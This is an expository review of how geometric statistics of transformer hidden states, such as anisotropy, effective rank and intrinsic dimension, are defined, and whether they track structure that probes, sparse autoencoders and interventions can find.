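# Do Geometric Measures of Transformer Hidden States Track Human-Legible Structure?

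## The statistics, and what counts as legible structure

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer updates every token's list, mixing in information from other tokens, and the model uses a token's list from the final layer to predict the next token. A token's list after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Hidden states have a fixed length in each model, such as 1,024 numbers in the open-weight model Bloom-560M and 4,096 in the larger Bloom-7B, which is also open-weight.

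Researchers study what information a model's hidden states carry in two ways. Some look for particular properties, such as whether the hidden state at a given layer reveals that a sentence is in the past tense or which language the text is in. Others treat thousands of hidden states as a cloud of points in a space with thousands of dimensions, and summarise the cloud's shape with a single number, such as how strongly the points crowd towards one direction or how many dimensions they fill. These geometric statistics are quick to compute and need no labelled examples, whereas looking for particular properties takes labels, training runs and human judgement. If the statistics rose and fell with what the slower methods find, researchers could use them to choose which layers or models to study closely. Checking whether they do requires careful definitions, because papers use the same name for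 different quantities and also call a single quantity by several names.

### Hidden states as a matrix

Stacking n hidden states from one layer, one row per token, gives an n × d matrix X, where d is the length of a hidden state. Studies differ in which tokens they use. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) uses all the tokens of one text. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (Li, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) uses only the last token of each of many texts. *The Shape of Learning* (Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues, 2023) uses batches of at least 4,096 token vectors from Wikipedia and averages over the batches. Two figures for the same layer may therefore describe different sets of vectors.

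The singular values of X describe how far the cloud extends in different directions. The square of the first, σ₁², is the largest sum of squared lengths that the n rows can have when projected onto a single line through the origin. σ₂² is the largest such sum among lines perpendicular to the first, and each later value is found the same way, using lines perpendicular to all the earlier ones. The squares add up to the total squared length of all the hidden states, so each σₖ² is the part of that total that falls along one direction. The cloud is shaped like a ball when the singular values are about equal and more like a needle when they fall off steeply.

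Subtracting the average hidden state from every row, which is called centring, changes what the singular values measure. It puts the origin in the middle of the cloud, so that σₖ²/(n − 1) is the cloud's variance along direction k, which is also the k-th eigenvalue λₖ of its covariance matrix. Without centring, a cloud far from the origin has a large first singular value merely because of its position. Razzhigaev and colleagues centre the hidden states, but Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues do not.

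### Five statistics

Anisotropy means unevenness across directions, and isotropy its absence. The oldest way of measuring it in language models is mean-cosine anisotropy, the average cosine similarity between the hidden states of unrelated tokens. The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Over all pairs of n vectors,

mean cosine = 2/(n(n − 1)) · Σᵢ<ⱼ cos(xᵢ, xⱼ),

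though in practice researchers sample pairs: *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) draws 1,000 per layer.

*IsoScore* (Rudman, Gillman and colleagues, 2021) showed that mean cosine depends heavily on the cloud's position and hardly at all on its shape. Each hidden state is the average vector m plus a deviation. If s² is the total variance of the deviations, two unrelated hidden states have an expected dot product of |m|² and an expected squared length of |m|² + s², so the mean cosine is roughly |m|²/(|m|² + s²). When the average vector is three times as long as the typical deviation, the mean cosine is about 0.9, whether the deviations fill thousands of directions evenly or lie along a single line at right angles to m. Centring the data reduces the mean cosine to zero whatever the shape, as *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) also notes. Mean cosine also ignores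 length, so very long and very short vectors count equally.

Top-direction share is the largest squared singular value divided by the sum of them all:

top-direction share = σ₁² / Σ σₖ².

Razzhigaev et al. and Queipo-de-Llano et al. also call this quantity anisotropy. It does not measure how the rest of the total is distributed, so a share of 0.5 is compatible with the other half lying along one further direction or spread over a thousand. On an uncentred matrix it also has the same weakness as the mean cosine, because it cannot fall below |m|²/(|m|² + s²). The cloud in the example above would have a share of at least 0.9 before centring. After centring, the share would be 1/4,096 if the deviations were spread evenly over 4,096 dimensions.

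Two further statistics use the whole list of singular values. Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of matrix rank that could take fractional values. Ordinary rank counts the nonzero singular values, however tiny. Effective rank divides each singular value by their sum, treats the results as probabilities, and takes the exponential of their entropy:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pₖ log pₖ), with pₖ = σₖ / Σ σⱼ.

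The effective rank is 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. Roy and Vetterli illustrate it with a 4 × 4 matrix whose entries depend on a correlation ρ. The matrix has rank 4 whenever |ρ| < 1, but its effective rank falls from 4 at ρ = 0 to about 3.1 at ρ = 0.5, and approaches 1 as ρ approaches 1.

The participation ratio is a softer count of the same kind, which researchers compute from the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix:

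participation ratio = (Σ λₖ)² / Σ λₖ².

The participation ratio equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, point out that adding a tiny eigenvalue barely changes it but raises the ordinary rank by one. Rudman and colleagues proposed IsoScore to address the flaws of the mean cosine. It measures how far the variances along the cloud's main directions are from being equal, and runs from 0 for a line to 1 for a ball in all d dimensions. Substituting the definitions reduces its formula to (participation ratio − 1)/(d − 1), so IsoScore is the participation ratio on a different scale.

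Sample size distorts the participation ratio more than its simple formula suggests. Under fairly mild assumptions, Chun and colleagues find that 1/measured ≈ 1/(number of inputs) + 1/(number of coordinates) + 1/true. In a transformer the researcher sees every coordinate, which removes the middle term, but a cloud with a true ratio of 500 would still measure about 333 on 1,000 tokens. Noise raises the ratio instead. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) uses token vectors averaged over contexts, where the remaining noise is spread about evenly over all directions and pulls the ratio up towards d. The variance behind that noise differed by a factor of seven hundred between training runs, so uncorrected comparisons between the runs would have been unreliable.

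Intrinsic dimension answers a different question: how many coordinates does one need locally, in the neighbourhood of a point, to describe the cloud? Razzhigaev and colleagues use the two-nearest-neighbour method. For each point, measure the distance r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to the next nearest, and form the ratio μ = r₂/r₁. If the points fill d′ local dimensions evenly, the fraction of points with a ratio below μ is

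F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d′),

and fitting a straight line to −log(1 − F) against log μ gives d′ as the slope. The principle is that in many dimensions most of the room lies far out, so the second neighbour is hardly farther away than the first. In one dimension the median ratio is 2; in ten it is 1.07.

This estimate uses only close neighbours, so it does not depend on how far the cloud stretches or how it bends. A thin thread that winds through fifty directions has an intrinsic dimension of 1 but can have a participation ratio near 50. Chun and colleagues add that neighbour-based estimates work well on small samples but are very sensitive to noise.

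### One spectrum, several answers

If a centred matrix has singular values (10, 10, 10, 10), its effective rank and participation ratio are both 4, and its top-direction share is one quarter. If the values are (10, 1, 1, 1), dividing each by their sum, 13, gives an effective rank of about 2.2. Many papers instead square the values and divide by the sum of the squares, 103, which gives an effective rank of about 1.2. The participation ratio is 103²/10,003, or about 1.06, and the top-direction share is 100/103, or about 0.97.

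The difference between 2.2 and 1.2 grows with the number of dimensions. A matrix with one singular value of 100 and 999 of size 1 has an effective rank of about 720 if one normalises the singular values and about 2.5 if one normalises their squares. From the same data, one researcher could report that the hidden states fill most of the available space and another that they have collapsed onto one or two dimensions. Real hidden states can have a similar spectrum, since a single token with a massive activation (a coordinate value far larger than the rest) can produce one.

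Published papers mix the conventions. In *RankMe* (2022), Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues brought effective rank to learned representations under that name, normalising the singular values themselves. Li and colleagues cite them but use the name RankMe for the exponential entropy of the covariance eigenvalues, which amounts to using the squares. *Logic Before Language* (2026) follows Li and colleagues. Both versions fit Roy and Vetterli's definition, which holds for any matrix. In the four-value example, it gives 2.2 when applied to X and 1.2 when applied to the covariance matrix of X. *LAYERSCOPE* (2026) reports both versions, and they differ even more there because its covariance version also centres the data and rescales every coordinate to equal variance, while its RankMe does neither. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues use squares without centring and report the entropy without taking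 the exponential.

Gowda and Mittal (2026), in *Representations Have Trajectories*, add stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. This is the inverse of the top-direction share. They report it alongside effective rank because stable rank responds mainly to one dominant direction, while effective rank responds to how many directions carry some weight.

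| Quantity | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 10, 1, 1, 1 | 100, then 999 ones | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective rank, singular values normalised | 4 | 2.2 | about 720 | Garrido and colleagues, as RankMe |
| Effective rank, squares normalised | 4 | 1.2 | 2.5 | Li and colleagues, also as RankMe |
| Participation ratio | 4 | 1.06 | 1.2 | Chun and colleagues |
| Stable rank | 4 | 1.03 | 1.1 | Gowda and Mittal |
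| Top-direction share | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0.91 | Razzhigaev and colleagues, as anisotropy |

The order of the first four rows has a mathematical basis. *Connectivity structure and dynamics of nonlinear recurrent neural networks* (2024) derives one step of it, that the participation ratio never exceeds the exponential entropy of the same eigenvalues. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) treats such counts as members of families in which one parameter sets how much the small singular values contribute. The counts all agree on a flat spectrum but differ on the steep spectra that trained transformers tend to have. Figures from two papers are comparable only if the papers use the same normalisation, centring and choice of tokens.

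### Three grades of legible structure

Structure in hidden states is legible if a person can name it and check that it is there. This definition has three versions, from weakest to strongest, and each has its own tool.

A property is decodable if a probe, a small classifier trained to read that property from hidden states, can recover it. To test for past tense, for example, a researcher runs several thousand labelled sentences through the model, whose weights stay fixed, and stores the hidden state h of each sentence's last token at one layer. A linear probe uses a weight vector w and an offset b to compute the score w·h + b, then turns the score into a probability with the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−score)). Training adjusts w and b until past-tense sentences score high and the others low, which places a flat boundary between the two groups of points. The researcher then measures accuracy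 on sentences not used in training. Chun and colleagues mention that linear probes on the middle layers of language models reliably tell harmful from harmless content.

The separate test sentences are essential because a linear probe on hidden states with 4,096 coordinates can fit any labelling of 4,000 training examples, even a random one, as long as the points are not specially aligned. Researchers usually prefer linear probes to deeper ones because a deep enough probe can compute the property from simpler information in the hidden states, so its success reveals little about how the model has arranged that information.

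A probe finds only what the researcher thought to label. Describable structure comes from the other end, with a search that proposes candidates first and a person who names them afterwards. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites hidden states as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. It has two steps. The encoder computes a list of activations, a = max(0, Wh + b), with many more entries than h has coordinates. The decoder rebuilds the hidden state as ĥ = c + a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + …, where each dᵢ is a direction of length 1 in the dictionary and c is a constant vector. Training minimises

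|h − ĥ|² + λ Σ aᵢ,

where the first term penalises bad reconstruction and the second penalises activity, so that for any one token nearly all the activations are zero. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest activations.

Each direction in the dictionary is a candidate feature. A feature is a direction, or a small group of directions, that carries one describable property. To identify the property, a person or another language model reads the passages where the direction's activation is highest and writes a description, such as "names of rivers". The description must then predict where the direction is active in new text. Many descriptions fit the strongest activations but don't fit the weaker ones. The reconstruction also always leaves out part of the hidden state, which the dictionary therefore doesn't describe.

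The strictest grade requires an intervention that shows the model using the structure. Hidden states can carry information that no later layer uses, and a probe would find it, as might an SAE. To test for use, the researcher changes the hidden state while the model is running and watches the output. The researcher can delete the component of h along a unit direction v, replacing h with h − (h·v)v, or copy in a hidden state from a different input. Steering adds a chosen vector, giving h + αv, to change what is read out or produced. If adding a past-tense direction turns the continuation into the past tense, later layers respond to that direction. Deletion tests whether the model relies on the direction in ordinary operation. In steering, a large α can push hidden states far outside their normal range and disturb the output for reasons unrelated to v, so the obvious comparison is a random vector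 of the same length.

### Why a link might exist, and why it might not

The best reason to expect the statistics to track legibility comes from collapse. If all the hidden states lie on one line, a probe has only one coordinate to work with and cannot tell most properties apart. The singular values reveal this without labels or training. Garrido and colleagues based their measure on Thomas Cover's theorem that a linear classifier can fit its training data better when its inputs have higher rank. They tested it on 11 datasets, using 110 image encoders trained with five self-supervised methods. For a given method, encoders with higher effective rank generally supported more accurate linear probes, and choosing training settings by rank alone gave almost the same accuracy as choosing them by labelled tests. Gowda and Mittal found that low rank was a similar warning sign in 4,084 small networks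 trained on synthetic tasks. Only 0.9% of runs that stayed at rank one reached a very low training loss, compared with 35% of runs that kept a high rank throughout, so high rank did not ensure low loss. Garrido and colleagues likewise treat high rank as necessary but not sufficient for good probe accuracy, and they advise comparing only runs of the same method. Their evidence also comes from convolutional image encoders and covers only decodable structure.

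These statistics may not track legible structure, because a single number carries no information about which property lies where. Shuffling the rows of the matrix X gives tokens the wrong hidden states, so that the vector for "Paris" might now be assigned to "although", but the set of points stays the same. Roy and Vetterli note that swapping rows preserves the effective rank, and the same is true of the other four statistics, yet a probe trained on the shuffled matrix would do no better than chance. A statistic can also change while the legible information remains. Whitening, a linear transformation that gives the data equal variance in every direction, can raise effective rank to its maximum without removing anything that a linear probe could read. It is also unsettled whether the correlation should be positive or negative. Garrido and colleagues find better probe performance at higher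 rank, while Chun and colleagues cite work on image networks and the visual cortex in which dimensionality tends to fall from stage to stage as classes become easier to separate with a flat boundary.

### Three claims to keep apart

Nothing in the definitions ties these statistics to legibility, so any link has to be a regularity of trained networks. The weakest link would be a correlation. For instance, layers or checkpoints with a higher effective rank might also be the ones where probes succeed or where SAE features have accurate descriptions. That would make the statistic a useful pointer to legibility, but a third factor may be producing the correlation. *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (Kulkarni, Springer and colleagues, 2026) found something similar for performance. It studied the unembedding matrix, which turns the final hidden state into a score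 for every possible next token, and concluded that the matrix's low effective rank can accompany a late decline in small models' performance without causing it. Training settings such as batch size influence both the rank and the performance.

A stronger claim is that changing the statistic changes legibility. Testing this means altering the geometry, perhaps with an extra penalty during training, and then repeating the probes, descriptions or interventions. But nobody can change the statistic by itself. Any method that raises the effective rank from 50 to 500 does so by rescaling or rewriting particular directions, and the effect on legibility may come from those directions and have little to do with the rank. The evidence would be more persuasive if raising the statistic in several unrelated ways had the same effect on legibility each time.

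The strongest claim is that stable geometry implies readable computation. In the loose sense, geometry is stable if a statistic keeps its value across texts or training checkpoints. In the narrow sense, geometric stability is the agreement between pairwise distances computed from two random halves of a representation's coordinates. For a computation to be readable, a person must be able to name its intermediate results and show by intervention that later steps depend on them. Finding a legible property in one layer is not enough. Any fixed function maps the same text to the same points every time it runs, even if nobody can follow how it does so, so geometry can be stable while the computation is completely opaque. Supporting the claim therefore requires cases where readable computation occurs with stable geometry and cases where both are absent.

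## The narrow cone in BERT and GPT-2

Concern about the shape of hidden states goes back to 2019 and to BERT and GPT-2, two models that are small by later standards. BERT fills in masked words using the text on both sides, and GPT-2 predicts each word from the text before it. Most of these studies used versions with 12 layers and hidden states of 768 coordinates. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) studied how much such models change a word's vector from one sentence to another. Cosine similarity between the two vectors can measure this, but it needs a baseline, so Ethayarajh also computed the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen words from different contexts.

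The baseline was very high. In GPT-2, the average cosine between unrelated words was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. BERT's hidden states also became more anisotropic with depth, although the average cosine was much higher in the second-to-last layer than in the last. ELMo, an older recurrent network, showed the same general rise, and only its input layer, which ignores context, was not anisotropic. Ethayarajh described the hidden states as occupying a narrow cone and suggested that the cone was at least a by-product of mixing context into word vectors.

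High anisotropy changes how a cosine should be interpreted. If the same word in two sentences has a cosine of 0.95, its two vectors are very similar when unrelated words average 0, but relatively far apart when unrelated words average 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the average for unrelated words, and by this adjusted measure the vectors in GPT-2's last layer kept almost no trace of which word they stood for. Ethayarajh also noted that linear probes could read parts of speech from models of this kind almost as accurately as the best specialised systems, so decodable structure and the cone were known to coexist from the beginning.

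### Why it was called degeneration

The name came from *Representation Degeneration Problem in Training Natural Language Generation Models* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2019), which studied a different set of vectors, the word embeddings that a model learns for each word in its vocabulary. Many models use the same embedding matrix to represent words at the input and to score candidate words at the output. In a transformer trained to translate English into German, almost all pairs of embeddings had a positive cosine. Gao and colleagues thought this was harmful in both roles, because input vectors should spread out to express different meanings, and output vectors should be far enough apart to distinguish candidate words.

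Their explanation rests on rare words. Each training step pulls the correct word's embedding towards the current hidden state and pushes every other embedding away from it. A rare word is hardly ever the correct one, so nearly all it receives is pushes. For a word that never occurs, with everything else fixed, training minimises the average over hidden states hᵢ of

log(exp(hᵢ·w) + Cᵢ),

where w is the word's embedding and Cᵢ does not depend on it. If some direction v has a negative dot product with every hidden state, moving w along v lowers every term, and the further it moves the lower they get. Such a direction exists exactly when the hidden states all lie strictly on one side of some plane through the origin. Gao and colleagues argue that layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step in transformers, makes this almost certain in practice. Rare words, which training treats much like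 absent ones, therefore drift the same way.

To widen the cone, they added the average cosine between embeddings to the training loss as a penalty. This improved perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 2.0 points on a small language-modelling dataset, and raised translation scores between English and German by about one point in each direction. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Representation Degeneration Problem in Language Modeling*, later proved that the penalty doesn't always prevent degeneration. Both papers concern learned weights, but researchers came to apply the term "degeneration" to the cone of hidden states that Ethayarajh had measured, and with it adopted the assumption that the cone was a defect.

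### One to three coordinates

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, asked which coordinates produce the high cosines. The cosine of two vectors u and v is a sum with one term per coordinate, and the term for coordinate i is

uᵢvᵢ / (|u||v|).

Averaging this term over many random pairs gives the coordinate's contribution to the mean cosine, and dividing that contribution by the mean cosine gives the coordinate's share. Suppose two vectors of 768 coordinates both have the value 30 in one coordinate and a random +1 or −1 in each of the others. Their expected cosine is 900/1,667, or 0.54, and all of it comes from the coordinate with the value 30.

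In some layers of real transformers, a few coordinates supply nearly all of the mean cosine between token vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel compared 500,000 random pairs drawn from 85,000 Wikipedia tokens in BERT, GPT-2 and two related transformers, RoBERTa and XLNet. In GPT-2's last layer, one coordinate supplied 76% of the mean cosine and the top three together supplied 97%. In XLNet's second-to-last layer, one coordinate supplied 99.6%. They called these dominant coordinates rogue dimensions. When they deleted the five largest contributors from each transformer layer, the mean cosine never exceeded 0.25. Word2Vec and GloVe, older methods that give each word a single fixed vector, had low mean cosines and no dominant coordinate.

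A coordinate that is large but constant would be fairly harmless, since it would raise all cosines by about the same amount and the differences between pairs would still come from the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel tested for this by deleting the coordinate that contributed most to the cosines and checking how well the new cosines predicted the original ones.

| Model and layer | Mean cosine | Share from largest coordinate | Variance in cosine explained without it |
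|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.89 | 76% | 82% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.75 | 66% | 57% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.51 | 88% | 5% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 0.88 | 97% | 3% |
| Word2Vec | 0.13 | 3% | 99.8% |

In BERT's layer 11, the cosine depends almost entirely on one of the 768 coordinates. GPT-2's largest coordinate behaves more like a constant, and most of the differences between pairs remain after it is removed. Models with similar mean cosines can therefore differ in how much their cosines reflect the rest of the hidden state.

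Timkey and van Schijndel also tested how much the models rely on each coordinate. They set one coordinate at a time to zero in each of the last four layers and measured how much the predicted word probabilities changed. Removing a rogue coordinate often changed the predictions more than removing an ordinary one, but far less than its contribution to cosine similarity would suggest. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the coordinates that dominated cosine similarity barely changed the predictions. The mismatch was smaller in BERT. The rogue values mostly marked full stops and the first position in the input. In most layers of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between the first tokens of different inputs was above 0.99, apattern that later work on massive activations investigated further.

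### What standardising recovers

If a few coordinates drown out the rest, putting all of them on the same scale should bring the rest back. Standardising does this by subtracting each coordinate's mean and dividing by its standard deviation:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ.

Timkey and van Schijndel tested the effect on 4,577 word pairs, drawn from four collections, that people had rated for similarity. They built one vector per word by averaging its hidden states over 200 to 500 sentences, then checked whether the cosines ranked the pairs as people did. With raw vectors, agreement fell sharply in the late layers, which earlier researchers had interpreted as a loss of word meaning. Standardising the vectors raised agreement in every layer of every model except BERT's early layers, and the late layers then did at least as well as the middle ones.

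Standardising is reversible, so it cannot have added information about meaning. The late layers already held that information, but cosine similarity had not revealed it. Removing five coordinates similarly changed Ethayarajh's finding about word identity. Representations of the same word in different contexts were then consistently more similar than those of two random words, including in GPT-2's last layer.

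Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation worked less well. It made the hidden states look isotropic by the mean cosine, but it did not substantially improve agreement with human judgments in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where one to three coordinates still varied so widely that they dominated every comparison. Removing the top seven principal components, the directions of greatest variance, also failed in the last layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa.

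This evidence concerns cosine similarity, which compares hidden states with a fixed formula. A linear probe learns a weight for each coordinate and can give a rogue coordinate a weight near zero, so it does not need the coordinates to have equal scales. This explains how probes could succeed inside the cone while cosine comparisons failed.

### Clusters, and a better score

In *Isotropy in the Contextual Embedding Space*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2021) identified isolated clusters in the hidden states of models such as BERT and argued that the states are isotropic within the clusters. On this view, much of the cone comes from the clusters' positions. If several clusters all lie far from the origin on the same side, the mean cosine is high even when the points in each cluster are spread evenly around its center.

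Rajaee and Pilehvar (2021), in *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy*, confirmed this only in part. They grouped hidden states automatically, centred each cluster and measured isotropy again. BERT and RoBERTa became almost isotropic, but GPT-2 remained far from it, contrary to what Cai and colleagues had found. Rajaee and Pilehvar suspected that the results differed because Cai and colleagues had relied on cosine similarity. Centring brings the mean cosine close to zero whatever the cluster's shape, so this metric could not have detected a cluster stretched along a single coordinate.

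Rudman and colleagues' IsoScore would reveal such stretching, because it compares variances, but a single rogue coordinate can dominate it too. If one of 768 uncorrelated coordinates has a variance of 1,000 and the others each have a variance of 1, the score is about 0.003, close to that of a straight line, even though 767 of the coordinates have equal variance. Standardising the coordinates raises the score to 1 without changing what a linear probe can read. A low IsoScore correctly describes the variances, but it doesn't distinguish a model that stores little information from one that stores a great deal alongside one high-variance coordinate.

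### Making models more or less isotropic

*On Isotropy Calibration of Transformer Models* (Ding et al., 2022) tested several methods for making hidden states more isotropic and found no consistent improvement across models and tasks. This is evidence against the cone being a defect, since removing a defect should help. Ding and colleagues connected their result to Cai and colleagues' finding that the space is already isotropic within clusters, which would leave calibration little to correct.

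In *Stable Anisotropic Regularization*, Rudman and Eickhoff built a training penalty from IsoScore*, a modified IsoScore that estimates the variances more reliably from small batches and has a usable gradient. The penalty can raise or lower isotropy. In many of their settings, keeping or increasing the anisotropy improved task performance, the opposite of what the degeneration account had led people to expect. The comparison with Gao and colleagues is indirect, because their penalty acted on word embeddings and this one acted on hidden states. All three studies judged success by task performance, so they don't show whether people could find more named structure in the altered models.

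Mickus and colleagues (2024) argue in *Isotropy, Clusters, and Classifiers* that isotropy might not be desirable, because perfect isotropy conflicts with tight clusters and with the objectives used to train linear classifiers. The conflict appears even with two classes of equal size. Their centres differ along one direction, so the distance between them adds variance only along that direction. In a perfectly isotropic space of 768 dimensions, that direction can hold just 1/768 of the total variance. Each of the other 767 directions must have the same variance, all of it within the classes. If the variance in each direction is 1, the expected squared distance is 1,534 between two members of the same class and 1,538 between members of different classes, even when the classes have no internal spread along the direction that separates them.

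A flat boundary still separates these two classes perfectly, so a probe would succeed. But the points no longer cluster by class, because they are almost as far from their own class as from the other. Training that gathers each class into a compact group must therefore make the space less isotropic, at least when there are far fewer classes than dimensions. One should expect some anisotropy in hidden states with well-organised classes, and a penalty that removed all of it would counteract that clustering.

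### Is the cone inherent to attention?

Gao and colleagues had traced the cone to rare words, an explanation that can be tested on transformers that have no rare words. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot, 2024) measured mean cosines in models that read characters or bytes. All of them were markedly anisotropic in at least one layer, and those that also predicted characters or bytes seemed to be more so. Every layer of the three speech transformers tested had a mean cosine of at least 0.2, so language isn't the cause either. Most convolutional image networks, which have no attention, were close to isotropic.

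Godey and colleagues then studied attention, which moves information between tokens in a transformer. Each token produces a query vector and a key vector, and the dot product of one token's query with another's key determines how strongly the first token draws on the second. They took a single untrained transformer block and added the same vector to all its inputs. The outputs were slightly more anisotropic than the inputs whatever the length of the added vector, and longer vectors made attention sharper, meaning that it concentrated on fewer tokens. Across saved checkpoints of a BERT model in training, the average query and average key moved along a shared line as attention sharpened. They propose that training favors sharp attention and that anisotropy arises along with it. The checkpoints show that the two develop together, but not that one causes the other.

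"Inherent" is also too strong for their own data. Of the image transformers in the study, MiT appeared isotropic and ViT had low mean cosines in every layer. *Anisotropy Is Not Inherent to Transformers* (Machina and Mercer, 2024) then challenged the claim for language models, identifying larger models in Pythia, an open model family with published checkpoints, as isotropic. These exceptions are consistent with attention tending to produce anisotropy, but not with it always doing so.

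A model can also be isotropic by the mean cosine and anisotropic by the share of variance in its top direction. If the hidden states are centred on the origin and stretched along one line, half point each way and the cosines cancel out. In *Global Divergence, Local Convergence*, Ben-Artzy and Schwartz (2026) compared transformers with Mamba, an architecture that replaces attention with a running summary of the text. By their measures, Pythia-1.4B is strongly anisotropic, with one direction holding a disproportionate share of the variance, while a Mamba model of the same size spreads its variance much more evenly.

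Their most direct evidence about attention comes from Jamba2, a model that mixes attention and Mamba layers. The top-direction share rose and the effective rank fell after each attention layer, and the Mamba layers that followed gradually reversed both changes. The layers all belong to one trained network, so differences in training data cannot explain the pattern.

Ben-Artzy and Schwartz also tested whether the difference in shape affects what a probe can read. They used sentences stating facts, such as a person's occupation or a country's capital, and trained probes to identify the answer from the hidden state of its last token. Each probe had a bottleneck of r dimensions, so its accuracy showed how small a subspace could carry the fact. For the same r, probes on transformers and Mamba models had closely matched accuracies at every depth. Deleting the leading principal components hurt both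 architectures by similar amounts, even though the first component dominates in transformers and not in Mamba. The nearest neighbours of individual tokens also largely agreed across the two architectures. Anisotropy would therefore be a poor guide to which architecture to probe, since the two differ greatly in anisotropy but hardly at all in how decodable their facts are.

### Gradients in the dominant directions

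Explaining why the dominant directions arise requires following a model through training. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) assumes that the vectors near any word lie close to a thin curved sheet. Training keeps common words near the centre of their patch, where the sheet is almost flat. A vector a small distance t from the centre along the sheet is displaced off the sheet by an amount of order t², so the weight updates it causes are smaller in the off-sheet directions by a factor of order t. Repeated updates would then strengthen the same few directions.

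Nobody can observe the sheet directly, so Bernas and colleagues substitute a subspace fitted to the data. For each model, layer and chosen token, they pool hidden states from the first 30% of training, subtract the mean and keep the leading principal components. They call the result a concept subspace and hold it fixed from then on. They next run the model on text and compute, for each token position j, the gradient δⱼ that training sends back to the layer's output. With xⱼ for the centred hidden state, they form the matrix

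B = Σⱼ δⱼ xⱼᵀ,

which is how the gradient of a linear layer's weights is built. The gradient energy of a subspace is the squared size of B restricted to that subspace, divided by its number of dimensions. Each concept subspace competes with a control of the same rank at right angles to it, and also with 20 random controls of that kind.

Across ten language models, the concept subspaces usually had far more energy per dimension early in training, often by a factor of ten or more. In EuroBERT-610M, a multilingual encoder, the ratio at the last layer fell from about 21 early in training to 1.6 late. Bernas and colleagues conclude that the cone forms mainly in the early phase. But the ratio rose from 69 to 256 at the output of EuroBERT-610M's first layer, and from 225 to 419 at the input of the first layer in ModernCamemBERT, a French model.

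In a second test, removing the concept subspace from the gradients at EuroBERT-610M's middle layer raised IsoScore* by 24% early in training, while removing the control subspace left it almost unchanged. Late in training the increase was below 2%, and in the last layers of two Pythia models, removing the concept subspace slightly lowered the score.

These results show that weight gradients concentrate in the directions where hidden states vary most. Some of that concentration arises because B is built by multiplying gradients by hidden states. Even if the δⱼ were unrelated to the xⱼ, the expected energy along a direction would be proportional to the variance of the hidden states along it, and principal components are by definition the directions with the most variance. The controls match the concept subspace in rank but not in variance. Assigning each δⱼ to a randomly chosen token would show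 how much of the ratio remains when gradients are no longer matched to their tokens.

The word "concept" also overstates what the procedure shows. Neither test identifies a property, trains a probe or changes a hidden state to see how the model responds. A plain-language summary of *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* describes the cone as a trace of training compressing language into "a small set of useful directions", but the tests measure how much gradient those directions receive, not what they are useful for. The directions could encode meaning, or mostly punctuation and position, as the rogue coordinates in GPT-2 did. Finding out would require labelled examples and interventions on the directions.

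## The peak in intrinsic dimension and what probes find there

Intrinsic dimension is a better guide to what a probe can read from a hidden state than anisotropy, which reveals little about it. In several language models, intrinsic dimension peaks partway through the layers, at about the depth where probes start to succeed on questions about grammar and meaning.

### From two distances to a dimension

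The usual estimator is the two-nearest-neighbour method, which Elena Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. Its formula for μ = r₂/r₁, the ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's, follows from the way volume grows with dimension. Suppose the points around a given point have constant density, at least as far as the second neighbour, and fill d′ dimensions. A ball of radius r then has a volume proportional to r^d′. If the second neighbour is at distance r₂, the first is equally likely to be anywhere inside the ball of radius r₂. The chance that it falls inside a smaller ball of radius r₂/μ is the ratio of the two volumes:

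P(r₁ < r₂/μ) = (r₂/μ)^d′ / r₂^d′ = μ^(−d′).

The first neighbour lies inside the smaller ball exactly when r₂/r₁ is greater than μ, so the fraction of points with a ratio up to μ is F(μ) = 1 − μ^(−d′). The density cancels out, so crowded and sparse regions of the cloud can contribute to the same estimate.

To fit the line whose slope is d′, the researcher sorts the ratios of all N points from smallest to largest and sets F at the i-th ratio to i/N. A quicker maximum-likelihood estimate is N divided by the sum of log μ over all points. If log μ averages 0.05, the estimated dimension is 20.

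Noise can inflate the estimate. A slightly fuzzy thread looks one-dimensional from far away, but at scales smaller than the fuzz it extends in every direction that the noise does. Researchers therefore repeat the estimate at several scales and look for a range where it hardly changes. Facco and colleagues did this by randomly discarding more and more of the points, which leaves neighbouring points further apart. GRIDE, a later extension, keeps all the points and compares the distance from each point to its 2k-th nearest neighbour with the distance to its k-th. Setting k to 1 gives the original method.

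In high dimensions, even a point's nearest neighbours can be far away. If 10,000 points fill a 20-dimensional ball evenly, the nearest neighbour of a point at the centre is typically about 63% of the way to the edge, because 0.63²⁰ is about 1/10,000, and the 32nd neighbour is about 75% of the way. Bends and density changes across much of the cloud can therefore affect the estimate of intrinsic dimension, so comparing estimates between layers is safer than treating an estimate of 20 as a literal count of coordinates.

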